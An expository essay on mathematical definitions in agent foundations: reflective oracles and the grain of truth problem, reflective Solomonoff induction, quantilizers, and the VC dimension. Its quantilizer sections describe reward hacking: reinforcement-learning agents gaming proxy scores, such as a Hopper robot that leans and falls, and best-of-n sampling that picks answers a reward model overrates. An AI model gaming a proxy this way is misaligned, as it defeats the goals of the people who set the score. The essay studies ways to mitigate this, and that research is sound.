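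The proof does better at explaining why players need no special status. It shows that agents can treat their opponents as part of the surroundings and still play as game theory predicts, provided that they all use the same oracle and judge actions by what those actions cause. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason why a player whose strategy is private should play its part in any particular equilibrium. Someone who notices that an opponent usually plays rock in rock, paper, scissors will naturally play paper. A better explanation would start with players who don't know one another's strategies and have to learn them.

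### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result of that kind for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might follow, revises them as the game goes on, and always plays a best response to those beliefs. If each player gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the others follow.

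Small examples of strategy sets that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Take the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent follows, the best response is a strategy of the same type. But if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside the set. A player who learns by updating such beliefs usually has to be more powerful than whatever it predicts.

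Leike and colleagues proposed the set of all strategies that a program with a fixed reflective oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set other players use, because a program with the oracle can predict other programs with the oracle. Game theorists had posed the problem of finding such a set long before reflective oracles existed, and had published several theorems that seemed to rule out a solution, so this is the definition's most impressive use.

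The same paper proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The original existence proof relied on the axiom of choice and gave no way to construct an oracle. Leike and colleagues numbered all possible queries and searched for an oracle in stages.

1. At stage k, the program proposes a probability of answering 1 for each of the first k queries, using multiples of 2⁻ᵏ.
2. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks that none of them yet contradicts the proposal.
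3. If the proposal passes, the program looks for a finer proposal at stage k + 1 that changes the earlier probabilities by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾.
4. If no finer proposal passes, the program goes back and tries a different one.

The search always has a proposal that passes at each stage, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding off its probabilities gives such proposals. Each stage has only finitely many proposals, so the program changes its choice there finitely often and the answers eventually settle. But the program can't tell whether a given answer is final, since another program that has produced no output for a million steps may still produce some. Wyeth and colleagues call the result surprising, and the 2015 definition was not designed to guarantee it.

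They also report that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it focused on games whose rules the players don't know. Their proof constructs a strategy inside the set that can represent a player's uncertainty about an opponent. For every strategy in the set, it gives each sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives. Players with these beliefs who know the payoffs of a repeated game come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about later rounds, their play approaches fair coin flips.

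This explains more than the theorem about single games, because the players begin with beliefs spread over a huge range of strategies. But much of the explanation still depends on the oracle. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that if tiny random amounts are added to the payoffs, players almost never face an exact tie, so they don't randomise and can't learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players' beliefs include programs that may never stop. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of those programs, which gives it enough influence to make the two actions tie exactly. The players' coin flips therefore still depend on the oracle's fixed point, which produces the tie.

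An earlier theorem by John Nachbar assumes that for every randomising strategy in the set there is a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomising strategy would make with at least some fixed probability. The reflective set violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the tth program on a list of all programs. Every deterministic strategy is on the list, so each one disagrees with this strategy in at least one round.

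Wyeth and colleagues revised the definition as they worked. Besides requiring the single number q, they allowed programs to output more than two symbols and gave outputs types, so that the oracle could treat actions and observations separately. They made these changes to make the proofs cleaner and to cover players with different sets of actions, much as contributors to Mathlib revise a definition after trying to prove things with it.

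If the players don't know the rules of the game, beliefs that include the truth are not enough for them to approach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the second always plays heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds. The second could do better, but it believes that any departure from heads would probably end its rewards forever, so it never tries tails. Players do approach equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means periodically picking one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while.

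### Solomonoff induction and agents that predict themselves

Reflective oracles also repair a defect in Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by combining all the programs that might be generating it, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The combined predictor "dominates" every hypothesis, meaning it gives each finite string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the hypothesis gives it. No hypothesis can therefore predict better than it by more than a limited amount.

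The defect in Solomonoff's theory is that its predictor can't calculate its own forecasts. No program can list all and only the computable probability distributions, so the theory also admits programs that may fail to output a next bit. This makes the predictor's forecasts for the next bit only limit-computable. Giving all the programs a deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the predictor's forecasts then can't be computed even with that oracle. A reflective oracle fills in the missing probabilities, and the predictor becomes one of its own hypotheses.

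Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, used this closure for agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. The agents' hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, and simpler universes get more weight. Building on reflective oracles, the researchers constructed a predictor called a reflective universal inductor and showed that such agents can satisfy the grain of truth condition with hypotheses that include every computable universe.

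This change in what the hypotheses cover also changes the outcome of games. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an AI agent plays against an exact copy of itself. An agent that considers only what its action causes will defect, because its choice doesn't affect the copy's. An agent with joint beliefs about itself and the copy takes its own choice as evidence of the copy's, so it can rationally cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a different kind of equilibrium, based on each agent's own beliefs about such similarities, and prove that their agents approximately converge to it. Nash equilibrium doesn't follow from reflective oracles alone, and Fallenstein and colleagues obtained it by combining them with agents who judge actions by their causal effects.

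In a related application, Wyeth and colleagues applied reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, a 2023 proposal that replaced an agent's planning with predictions of its own future behaviour. The proposal's theorems assumed that the agent belonged to the set of strategies it considered, but the proposal didn't construct such a set. The strategies that use a reflective oracle form one.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, kept Wyeth and colleagues' revised definition and asked what the improved predictor can learn. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn a simple pattern in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Kusum proved that the reflective predictor learns every computable partial rule of this kind, including rules that only limit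 the probability of the next bit to some range.

The proof compares the predictor with a modified copy of itself. The copy follows the rule wherever the rule applies and otherwise repeats the predictor's forecasts. Because programs with the oracle can access those forecasts, the copy is one of the hypotheses that the predictor dominates, so it can't do much better than the predictor. But if the predictor kept breaking the rule, the copy's advantage over it would grow without limit. The argument fails for Solomonoff's original predictor because the copy is not one of its hypotheses. This is a good explanatory proof, since it depends directly on the property that the oracle adds, and the same argument yields further theorems when the rule changes.

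The theorem also limits errors. If a rule takes K bits to describe, the expected number of forecasts that fall outside the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 35(K + C), where C is a constant whose value the theorem doesn't give. If K + C were 100, the limit would be about 3,500 forecasts in an infinite sequence. The proof of timely learning for logical inductors gives no such limit.

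Kusum also proved that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, as long as it makes enough forecasts in the range being tested. Logical inductors and Kakade and Foster's deterministic forecasters have a related property, though in Kusum's setting each bit becomes known before the next forecast. Three definitions of good forecasting therefore share a consequence, but that does not show they are equivalent.

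Kusum also proved that a dominating predictor can be chosen so that its forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis it dominates. The construction stores each hypothesis's probabilities in the forecasts for a list of histories, each a run of 1s followed by a 0. For example, a probability of 0.6 becomes a forecast of ⅓ + 0.6/3, or about 0.53, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers the original probability. No sequence passes through more than one history on the list, so the change hurts the predictor's performance very little. But Kusum designed this predictor to be informative, and leaves open whether the standard one has the same property.

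### Which ideas people reached separately

Most of this later use comes from a connected group of collaborators. Jessica Taylor co-wrote the 2015 and 2016 papers and the one by Wyeth and colleagues. Jan Leike co-wrote the last two of these, and Cole Wyeth was one of Kusum's mentors. They have applied the definition to problems that other people posed, which is better evidence than if their papers had only extended one another. Still, a count of papers would overstate how many people independently chose to work with the definition.

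Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, are the best candidates for independent discovery. In an online discussion of their paper, one of them named its sources as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's work on agents embedded in their environments, Kalai and Lehrer's theorems, the group's own experiments, and Leike's earlier work on reflective oracles. The same author said the group did most of its work without knowing of the paper by Wyeth and colleagues, which appeared online in 2025. This can't be true of Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote both papers. Wyeth said the two groups had been in contact for some months and had separately arrived at the idea of a joint distribution over actions and observations with a grain of truth.

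The groups therefore separately reached a way to use reflective oracles, but both took the oracles themselves from the same earlier work. Their constructions also differ. Wyeth described the differences as fairly technical and placed the reflective universal inductor halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction. Given the shared origins, the groups' agreement slightly supports the idea of joint prediction and barely supports the definition of a reflective oracle.

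Philosophers had already described a similar consistency condition. Fallenstein and colleagues cite James Joyce and Allan Gibbard's account of self-ratification, in which a rational choice must still look best given the evidence that one is making it. Against an accurate predictor in matching pennies, choosing heads fails this test because the opponent will have foreseen it, while flipping a coin passes. Nash equilibrium is the closest proven match, since the 2015 theorems convert equilibria into oracles and back for finite lists of queries. Although Nash worked on a different question 65 years earlier, the designers of the oracle had his idea in mind, so the match is not a coincidence.

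### The choice of oracle

Many oracles satisfy the definition, and they can lead to different outcomes. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each scores 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. There are three equilibria: both choose left, both choose right, or each chooses at random with probability ½. A reflective oracle exists for each, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one. Two drivers who use the same oracle of the first or second type always pass safely. If one uses an oracle of the first type and the other an oracle of the second, they always collide, even though both oracles satisfy the definition.

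Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is much easier to accept for an agent that only predicts itself. Learning doesn't remove the dependence on arbitrary choices either. Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that two players who use Thompson sampling in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may not end up cooperating, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their starting beliefs and on chance.

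The choice of oracle also affects what programs can compute. For a program that never stops on any input, the conditions allow the oracle to supply any probabilities, so it could use them to store arbitrary information. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles could even store which ordinary programs stop, although Leike and colleagues proved that no single method extracts this information from every reflective oracle. "Computable with a reflective oracle" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the oracle, whereas Gödel valued Turing's notion of computability because it did not depend on such choices.

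Every reflective oracle lets programs compute all the distributions that ordinary programs can calculate to any desired precision. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether there are other distributions that programs can compute with every reflective oracle. They also leave open to what extent reflective oracles are the only way to obtain a grain of truth. An answer to either question would be better evidence about whether the definition is natural than another application would.

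Finally, no program can be a reflective oracle, so anyone who wanted to use one would have to settle for a finite list of queries or rely on the staged search, which could reverse an answer after an agent had acted on it. Leike's thesis calls its solution to the grain of truth problem "purely theoretical", but suggests that such approximations might lead to practical methods.

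## Quantilizers under the four tests

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI, which announced her paper in November 2015, gave the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. If its score counts only money, the agent has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

Taylor's remedy relies on a base distribution, such as the actions people would ordinarily take. People make mistakes but rarely cause disasters, so an agent that departs from their behaviour only to a limited degree should rarely cause them either.

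### The rule and its guarantee

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and let q be a fraction between 0 and 1. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by score and works down from the best until it has covered a total base probability of q. It then picks one of the covered actions at random, each with probability D(a)/q, except the last one, which gets the remaining probability.

For example, suppose four actions have base probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, from best to worst, and q is 0.1. The best action gets a probability of 5%/0.1 = 50%. The next action's cap is 15%/0.1 = 150%, so it gets the remaining 50%, and the other two get nothing. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it always takes the best action that has any base probability.

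Let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost of action a that the score leaves out. The quantilizer picks a with probability at most D(a)/q, so its expected cost is at most the sum of D(a)c(a)/q over all actions, which is 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution.

If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. If that probability is one in a million under the base distribution, it is therefore at most one in ten thousand for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. It reaches this limit only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action might cause the disaster with certainty.

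No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. Suppose that, for every non-negative cost, the expected cost under a rule S is at most 1/q times the expected cost under D. For a cost that is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others, this means S(a) is at most D(a)/q, so the guarantee is equivalent to a cap on the probability of each action. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score under these caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other allocation gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, and moving probability to the better action never lowers the expected score.

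The definition doesn't specify how to divide probability among actions that tie at the boundary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) settles this by dividing the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. This changes neither the cap nor the expected score.

### Best-of-n sampling and the choice of distance

Quantilizers clearly unify imitation and optimisation, since both are extreme cases of one rule. Comparing them with best-of-n sampling is harder. Developers use this method to improve a language model's answers by drawing n answers, scoring them with a reward model, and returning the highest-scoring one.

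In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse best-of-n sampling by replacing each score with its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1. Draws from the base distribution have evenly spread percentiles, with density 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its percentile is nuⁿ⁻¹. This never exceeds n, so best-of-100 sampling has the same worst-case factor of 100 as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

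The two rules still differ in their average scores and in their distance from the base distribution. A common measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average natural logarithm of the factor by which a rule multiplies the probability of what it picks, measured in nats. Best-of-n sampling has a mean percentile of n/(n + 1) and a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. A quantilizer has a mean percentile of 1 − q/2 and a divergence of ln(1/q).

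| Rule | Worst-case factor | Mean score percentile | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 100 | 99.01 | 3.6 |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 1,000 | 100 | 99.45 | 4.3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 | 99.50 | 4.6 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.027 | 37 | 98.65 | 3.6 |

Picking at random from the top 10 of 1,000 draws is intermediate between best-of-100 sampling and a quantilizer. Each of the 1,000 draws is returned with probability at most 1/10, so no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 100. Best-of-100 sampling is the smallest case of picking at random from the top 1% of draws, and the quantilizer is the limit as the number of draws grows. A commenter in the online thread *Explained simply quantilizers* describes another way to build a quantilizer, which is to estimate the threshold score by sampling from a trusted language model and then reject answers below it.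 With q = 0.01, this takes 100 draws on average once the threshold is known, so it takes about as much computation as best-of-100 sampling.

Among the rules with a factor of 100, the quantilizer has the highest mean percentile, as the optimality proof requires. Best-of-100 sampling scores lower because 37% of the time none of its draws is in the top 1%. The order reverses when both have a divergence of 3.6 nats, where the quantilizer's mean percentile is 98.65 and that of best-of-100 sampling is 99.01. The best rule for a given divergence is exponential tilting, which multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential function of its score. At the same divergence, best-of-100 sampling matches its mean percentile to two decimal places.

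All of these rules aim for a high score while staying close to the base distribution, and how high a score they can reach depends on how one measures closeness. Definitions of randomness depended on the permitted gamblers in a similar way. Here, though, there is a good reason to prefer the quantilizer's measure, because a small divergence does not limit hidden costs. Suppose a disaster has a base probability of 10⁻¹² and a cost of 10¹⁰, for an expected cost of 0.01. A rule that raises its probability to one in a thousand, and keeps the relative probabilities of all other outcomes the same, has a divergence of only about 0.02 nats but an expected cost of 10 million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the expected cost to 1 at most.

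*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) draws a similar conclusion about language models trained on learned rewards. Penalising divergence from the original model does not prevent failure if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common. The cap is therefore the better measure of closeness for unknown harms, and it leads to the quantilizer without special cases that would make the definition gerrymandered.

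### Costs, benefits and what the proofs explain

The proof of the cost guarantee uses only the cap, and it shows why hidden harms stay limited. In Werndl's terms, the definition is condition-justified, because it is equivalent to a guarantee that people would want anyway. The guarantee follows almost immediately from the definition, but the optimality proof is more informative, because it derives the ranking and the cut-off from a requirement that includes neither.

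Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tests how much the result depends on its assumptions. He splits an action's true value into its explicit score and a hidden reward, which is negative for harms the score leaves out. He assumes the base distribution consists of human demonstrations whose average hidden reward is at least −k. If hidden rewards are never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q.

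The guarantee weakens if the score also leaves out benefits. Suppose 90% of demonstrations have a hidden reward of 1 and the other 10% have a hidden reward of −9. The average is 0, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the harmful 10% also have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from them and loses 9 points every time. Unscored benefits from most people's actions can therefore hide the harm caused by a minority.

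Carey proves two further results for other assumptions:

- If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee comes either from always taking the top score or from imitating the demonstrations. No quantilizer between these extremes does better.
- If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Every other rule takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. The first could be terrible and the second wonderful, with the average among the demonstrators still acceptable.

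These proofs are good explanations because each shows which assumption the result depends on. They also show that quantilizers are the best response to an imperfect score when the score may overstate an action's value but does not understate it by much. Taylor's theorem is easy to misread as covering every imperfect score.

Even then, the best value of q may be 1, which is imitation. Imitation guarantees the demonstrations' average score minus k. If k is 1 and q is 0.1, the quantilizer guarantees its own average score minus 10, so its guarantee is better only if its average score is more than 9 above the demonstrations' average.

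### Conditional value at risk

Risk managers in finance use the same mathematics to measure how large losses are in bad cases. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst fraction q of outcomes. If ten losses of $1 to $10 are equally likely and q is 0.2, the conditional value at risk is the average of $9 and $10, or $9.50. If the ten numbers are scores instead of losses, the same calculation gives 9.5, the expected score of a quantilizer with q = 0.2.

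This holds in general. Let F⁻¹(p) be the score at percentile p of the base distribution. The quantilizer spreads its choice evenly over the percentiles from 1 − q to 1, so its expected score is

(1/q) × the integral of F⁻¹(p) from p = 1 − q to p = 1.

With losses instead of scores, this is the formula for conditional value at risk. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) includes it in a family of risk measures that are weighted averages of F⁻¹(p). The expected score of best-of-n sampling is also such an average, with weights npⁿ⁻¹. Engineers call the tail average a superquantile, and *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) uses it to design for worst-case outcomes.

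Conditional value at risk is also the highest expected loss an opponent could cause if they could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q. The opponent does best by putting as much probability as possible on the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on. Quantilizers are optimal by the same argument, with scores in place of losses.

Carey's review of related work does not mention conditional value at risk, and no paper appears to have pointed out the connection, though it is simple enough that someone may have noticed it. Finance researchers were trying to measure bad outcomes and Taylor was trying to choose good actions safely, so neither is likely to have taken the idea from the other. The match therefore supports the claim that the cap and the tail average belong together, though less strongly because averaging over a tail is an obvious thing to do. It does not show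 that sampling from the tail is the right way to make an agent safe, since the finance researchers were not studying that problem.

Carey reports a more direct, independent rediscovery of quantilization by Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch in *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017). They were working on planning, in which an agent uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its actions. The score is the predicted performance, which is unreliable when the model has errors. Carey says they did not analyse in much detail why quantilization works. He does not prove that their method meets Taylor's definition, so it may be only a near-match.

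### From corrupted rewards to human demonstrations

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, for instance because of a faulty sensor. Their quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. If 100 states meet the threshold and 4 of them are corrupted, the agent has a 4% chance of picking a corrupted one, while an agent that seeks the highest observed reward might stay in a corrupted state permanently.

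"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" compares a quantilizer with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and favours the best, and with softmax, which picks better actions more often. It concludes that randomising can partly manage corrupted rewards under some assumptions. Its quantilizer adapts Taylor's definition by fixing a threshold score instead of a fraction of the base distribution.

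Carey tested quantilizers on harder tasks in 2019, using small neural networks that imitated the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In each task he gave the agents a proxy score and measured a true score that differed from it.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Usual score, −1 per time step |
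| Hopper: make a one-legged robot hop | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time upright plus distance |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

Reinforcement learning agents trained on the proxy gamed it in all three tasks. For example, the Hopper agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had better true scores than these agents in every task, although the theory did not guarantee this in any of them. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation.

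Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem, because its hidden reward is never positive. The failure to beat imitation there does not contradict the theorem, which only gives a lower limit on performance, and that limit may be below imitation's performance. Carey also points out that his networks only approximated a quantilizer and learned from a sample of the base distribution. With 380 demonstrations, the top 1% is about four games. A network that learns from four games will sometimes do things that nobody demonstrated, and the cap does not cover those actions.

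Few researchers followed up on these experiments. In the online post *When to use quantilization*, Carey ranked quantilization among the best innovations in AI safety and noted that the field had paid it little attention. The 2022 work on power-seeking did use the definition, but not to argue that quantilization is safe. It includes quantilization in its results on rules that people can redirect by changing the score, and such rules tend to seek power.

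Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Taylor but does not expect methods that uniformly limit optimisation to be worthwhile, because they would significantly reduce performance. The cap could have this effect because it limits successes as well as disasters. If one base attempt in 10,000 solves a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most 1% of the time.

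### Reward hacking in sampled language models

Researchers who sample from language models have since encountered the problem that quantilizers address, mostly without using the definition. As n grows, best-of-n sampling increasingly picks answers that the reward model overrates, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the true reward while the proxy reward is still rising.

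In their first experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, and scored them with another model. They set the true reward equal to this score except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the score rose. The average true reward of best-of-n sampling increased and then declined as n grew.

Soft best-of-n sampling picks randomly among the n answers, with probabilities that grow exponentially with their scores. A parameter λ controls how strongly it favours high scores. Even when the proxy was inaccurate only for the top 5% of answers, soft sampling with the best λ achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n sampling once n reached about 50.

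Their second, more realistic experiment used a large reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by the large model, in some runs with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. They then applied the sampling methods to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Where reward hacking occurred, soft sampling with a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward without the decline. When a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, it was best not to use the proxy at all.

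Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, whatever the true reward is, its expected value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. This is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy score is below the 50th percentile or between the 90th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-n sampling is then 0.60 for n = 1, 0.39 for n = 3, 0.95 for n = 50 and 0.37 for n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is the case they mainly have in mind.

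Two more recent studies are less optimistic about random selection or avoid it.

- In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers applied best-of-n sampling to models that control robots. Without it, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With n = 75, the better settings of soft selection did about 8 to 9 points better than this, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best on both safe completion and violations for every type of scoring error, and the researchers call the benefit modest.
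- In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), researchers kept best-of-n sampling but subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer whose reward estimate was uncertain. They tested the method on mathematics and reasoning problems. Like Taylor, they assume that scores are reliable for typical answers and unreliable for unusual ones, but they correct the scores and leave the selection rule alone.

Theoretical work suggests that the size of the problem depends on how scoring errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. If errors are normally distributed, the problem is much milder. The experimental results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* are consistent with this. As n increased from 1 to 65,536, true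 value kept rising when errors were normal, but never rose significantly above zero when errors followed the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution.

These findings support the idea behind quantilizers, that strong selection on an imperfect score eventually does harm and weaker selection can avoid it. They give less support to the way quantilizers weaken selection. In the first experiment by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of responses. Best-of-50 sampling picks from that group 92% of the time, while a quantilizer with the same worst-case factor (q = 0.02) always picks from it. The quantilizer does worse here because it chooses only from the 2% of responses with the highest scores.

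This does not conflict with the mathematics either. A cap of 50 gives no protection against a harm that affects 5% of base answers, since 50 × 5% is more than 100%. The guarantee matters for harms that are very rare in the base distribution, which an experiment with a few thousand samples would hardly ever include. So the experiments test the quantilizer on frequent, moderate errors rather than the rare, severe ones for which the theorem is most useful.

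### The base distribution, repeated choices and q

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected it. But they also ask where trusted distributions come from.

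Human behaviour is one candidate for the base distribution, but a program needs a model of it, and the model may make disasters much more likely than they are in human behaviour. If it raises the base probability of disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand, the limit on the quantilizer's probability of disaster at q = 0.01 rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten. It takes about 3 million samples without a disaster to be 95% confident that the model's rate is below one in a million, and a person would have to recognise any disasters among them.

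Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee, as MIRI acknowledged when it announced the paper. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-a-million base probability of disaster. Ordinary behaviour would have about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster. With q = 0.01, that chance could be as high as 63%.

Quantilizing each choice separately gives weaker protection against harms that require a particular combination of choices. Ten successive choices, each with a factor of 100, can raise the probability of a particular sequence by a factor of 10²⁰. To keep the factor for the whole sequence at 100, the agent would need q = 0.63 for each choice, which is close to imitation. It could instead rank complete plans and quantilize once, but then it needs a trusted distribution over plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the definition to whole policies in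 a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated decisions, and treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty.

The q values multiply in the same way if developers train a model to imitate a quantilizer and then use that model as the next base distribution. If the score stays the same, three rounds at q = 0.1 have the effect of one round at q = 0.001.

Finally, the definition does not determine q. A designer who knew k, the average hidden cost of the base distribution, could use the guarantee to choose q. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the quantilizer's guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q is the square root of 2k. With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, and the guaranteed value is 0.8, compared with 0.48 for imitation. But k measures harms that the designer left out of the score, often because nobody had thought of them, so the designer would have to guess k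 instead of choosing q arbitrarily.

Khalaf and colleagues set their parameters with an algorithm that needs samples of the true reward, which is practical when a slower, more accurate judge is available. Everitt and colleagues left open whether an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. If the designer knows how errors are distributed, random selection may be unnecessary. A commenter in the online thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* points out that the designer could then calculate the best percentile and always take the action there, but that the result is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes about the distribution.

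## Whether mathematical merit shows progress on the intended problem

The theorem about quantilizers and hidden costs is correct, yet quantilizers can do worse than simpler rules when errors in a score are common and moderate. So a definition can be good mathematics and still fail to address the problem it was meant for. The risk is greater for logical inductors and reflective oracles, because nobody can run them to check.

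People who defend such definitions often reason that if a definition is natural and fruitful, we must now understand its target better. The target is the thing outside mathematics that the definition is meant to describe, such as good reasoning. This inference depends on three assumptions:

- The people who judged the definition natural and fruitful judged it correctly.
- The target has a natural definition for somebody to find.
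- This definition fits the target closely enough for its theorems to apply there.

The four tests provide evidence only about the definition's merit. A mathematician could apply all of them to logical inductors without knowing that anyone meant logical inductors to describe good reasoning.

Inferring progress from mathematical merit worked for computability. Turing published his definition about a decade before engineers built general-purpose electronic computers, and it fitted them. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, treats this as a precedent for finding the right definition of an agent before anyone builds a powerful one. Altair describes Turing as trying to understand computation in order to build better computers, but this is doubtful, since the 1936 paper concerns Hilbert's decision problem. The precedent is still good, but Turing also analyzed how a human calculator works, which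 gave people a reason to expect his definition to fit regardless of how many theorems it led to.

### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension

A definition from machine learning had a different history. A learning program uses labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat", to choose a classifier (a rule for labelling new cases) from a class of candidates. Statisticians want to know when a classifier that does well on the examples will also do well on new cases from the same source.

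Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis answered this with a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling the points 0 or 1, some classifier in the class gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

For example, suppose each classifier labels the numbers in some interval 1 and all other numbers 0. The class shatters any two numbers, because an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither. It can't shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

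The central lemma limits how many ways a class of VC dimension d can label n points. The limit is the number of subsets of the n points that have at most d members. For intervals and 10 points, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, out of 1,024 possible labellings. The limit grows roughly like nᵈ, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each added point.

This difference explains why a finite VC dimension makes learning possible. A classifier that is wrong about a tenth of new cases has less than one chance in a billion of getting 200 random examples right. A program goes wrong only if some bad classifier in the class gets all the examples right. Classifiers that label the relevant points identically get the same examples right, so the number of separate chances for this to happen grows like a power of n, while the probability of each shrinks exponentially.

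If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every m the class shatters some set of 2m points. Suppose someone labels these points by tossing coins and draws m examples from them. Some classifier in the class labels every point correctly, but the program sees at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of new cases wrong.

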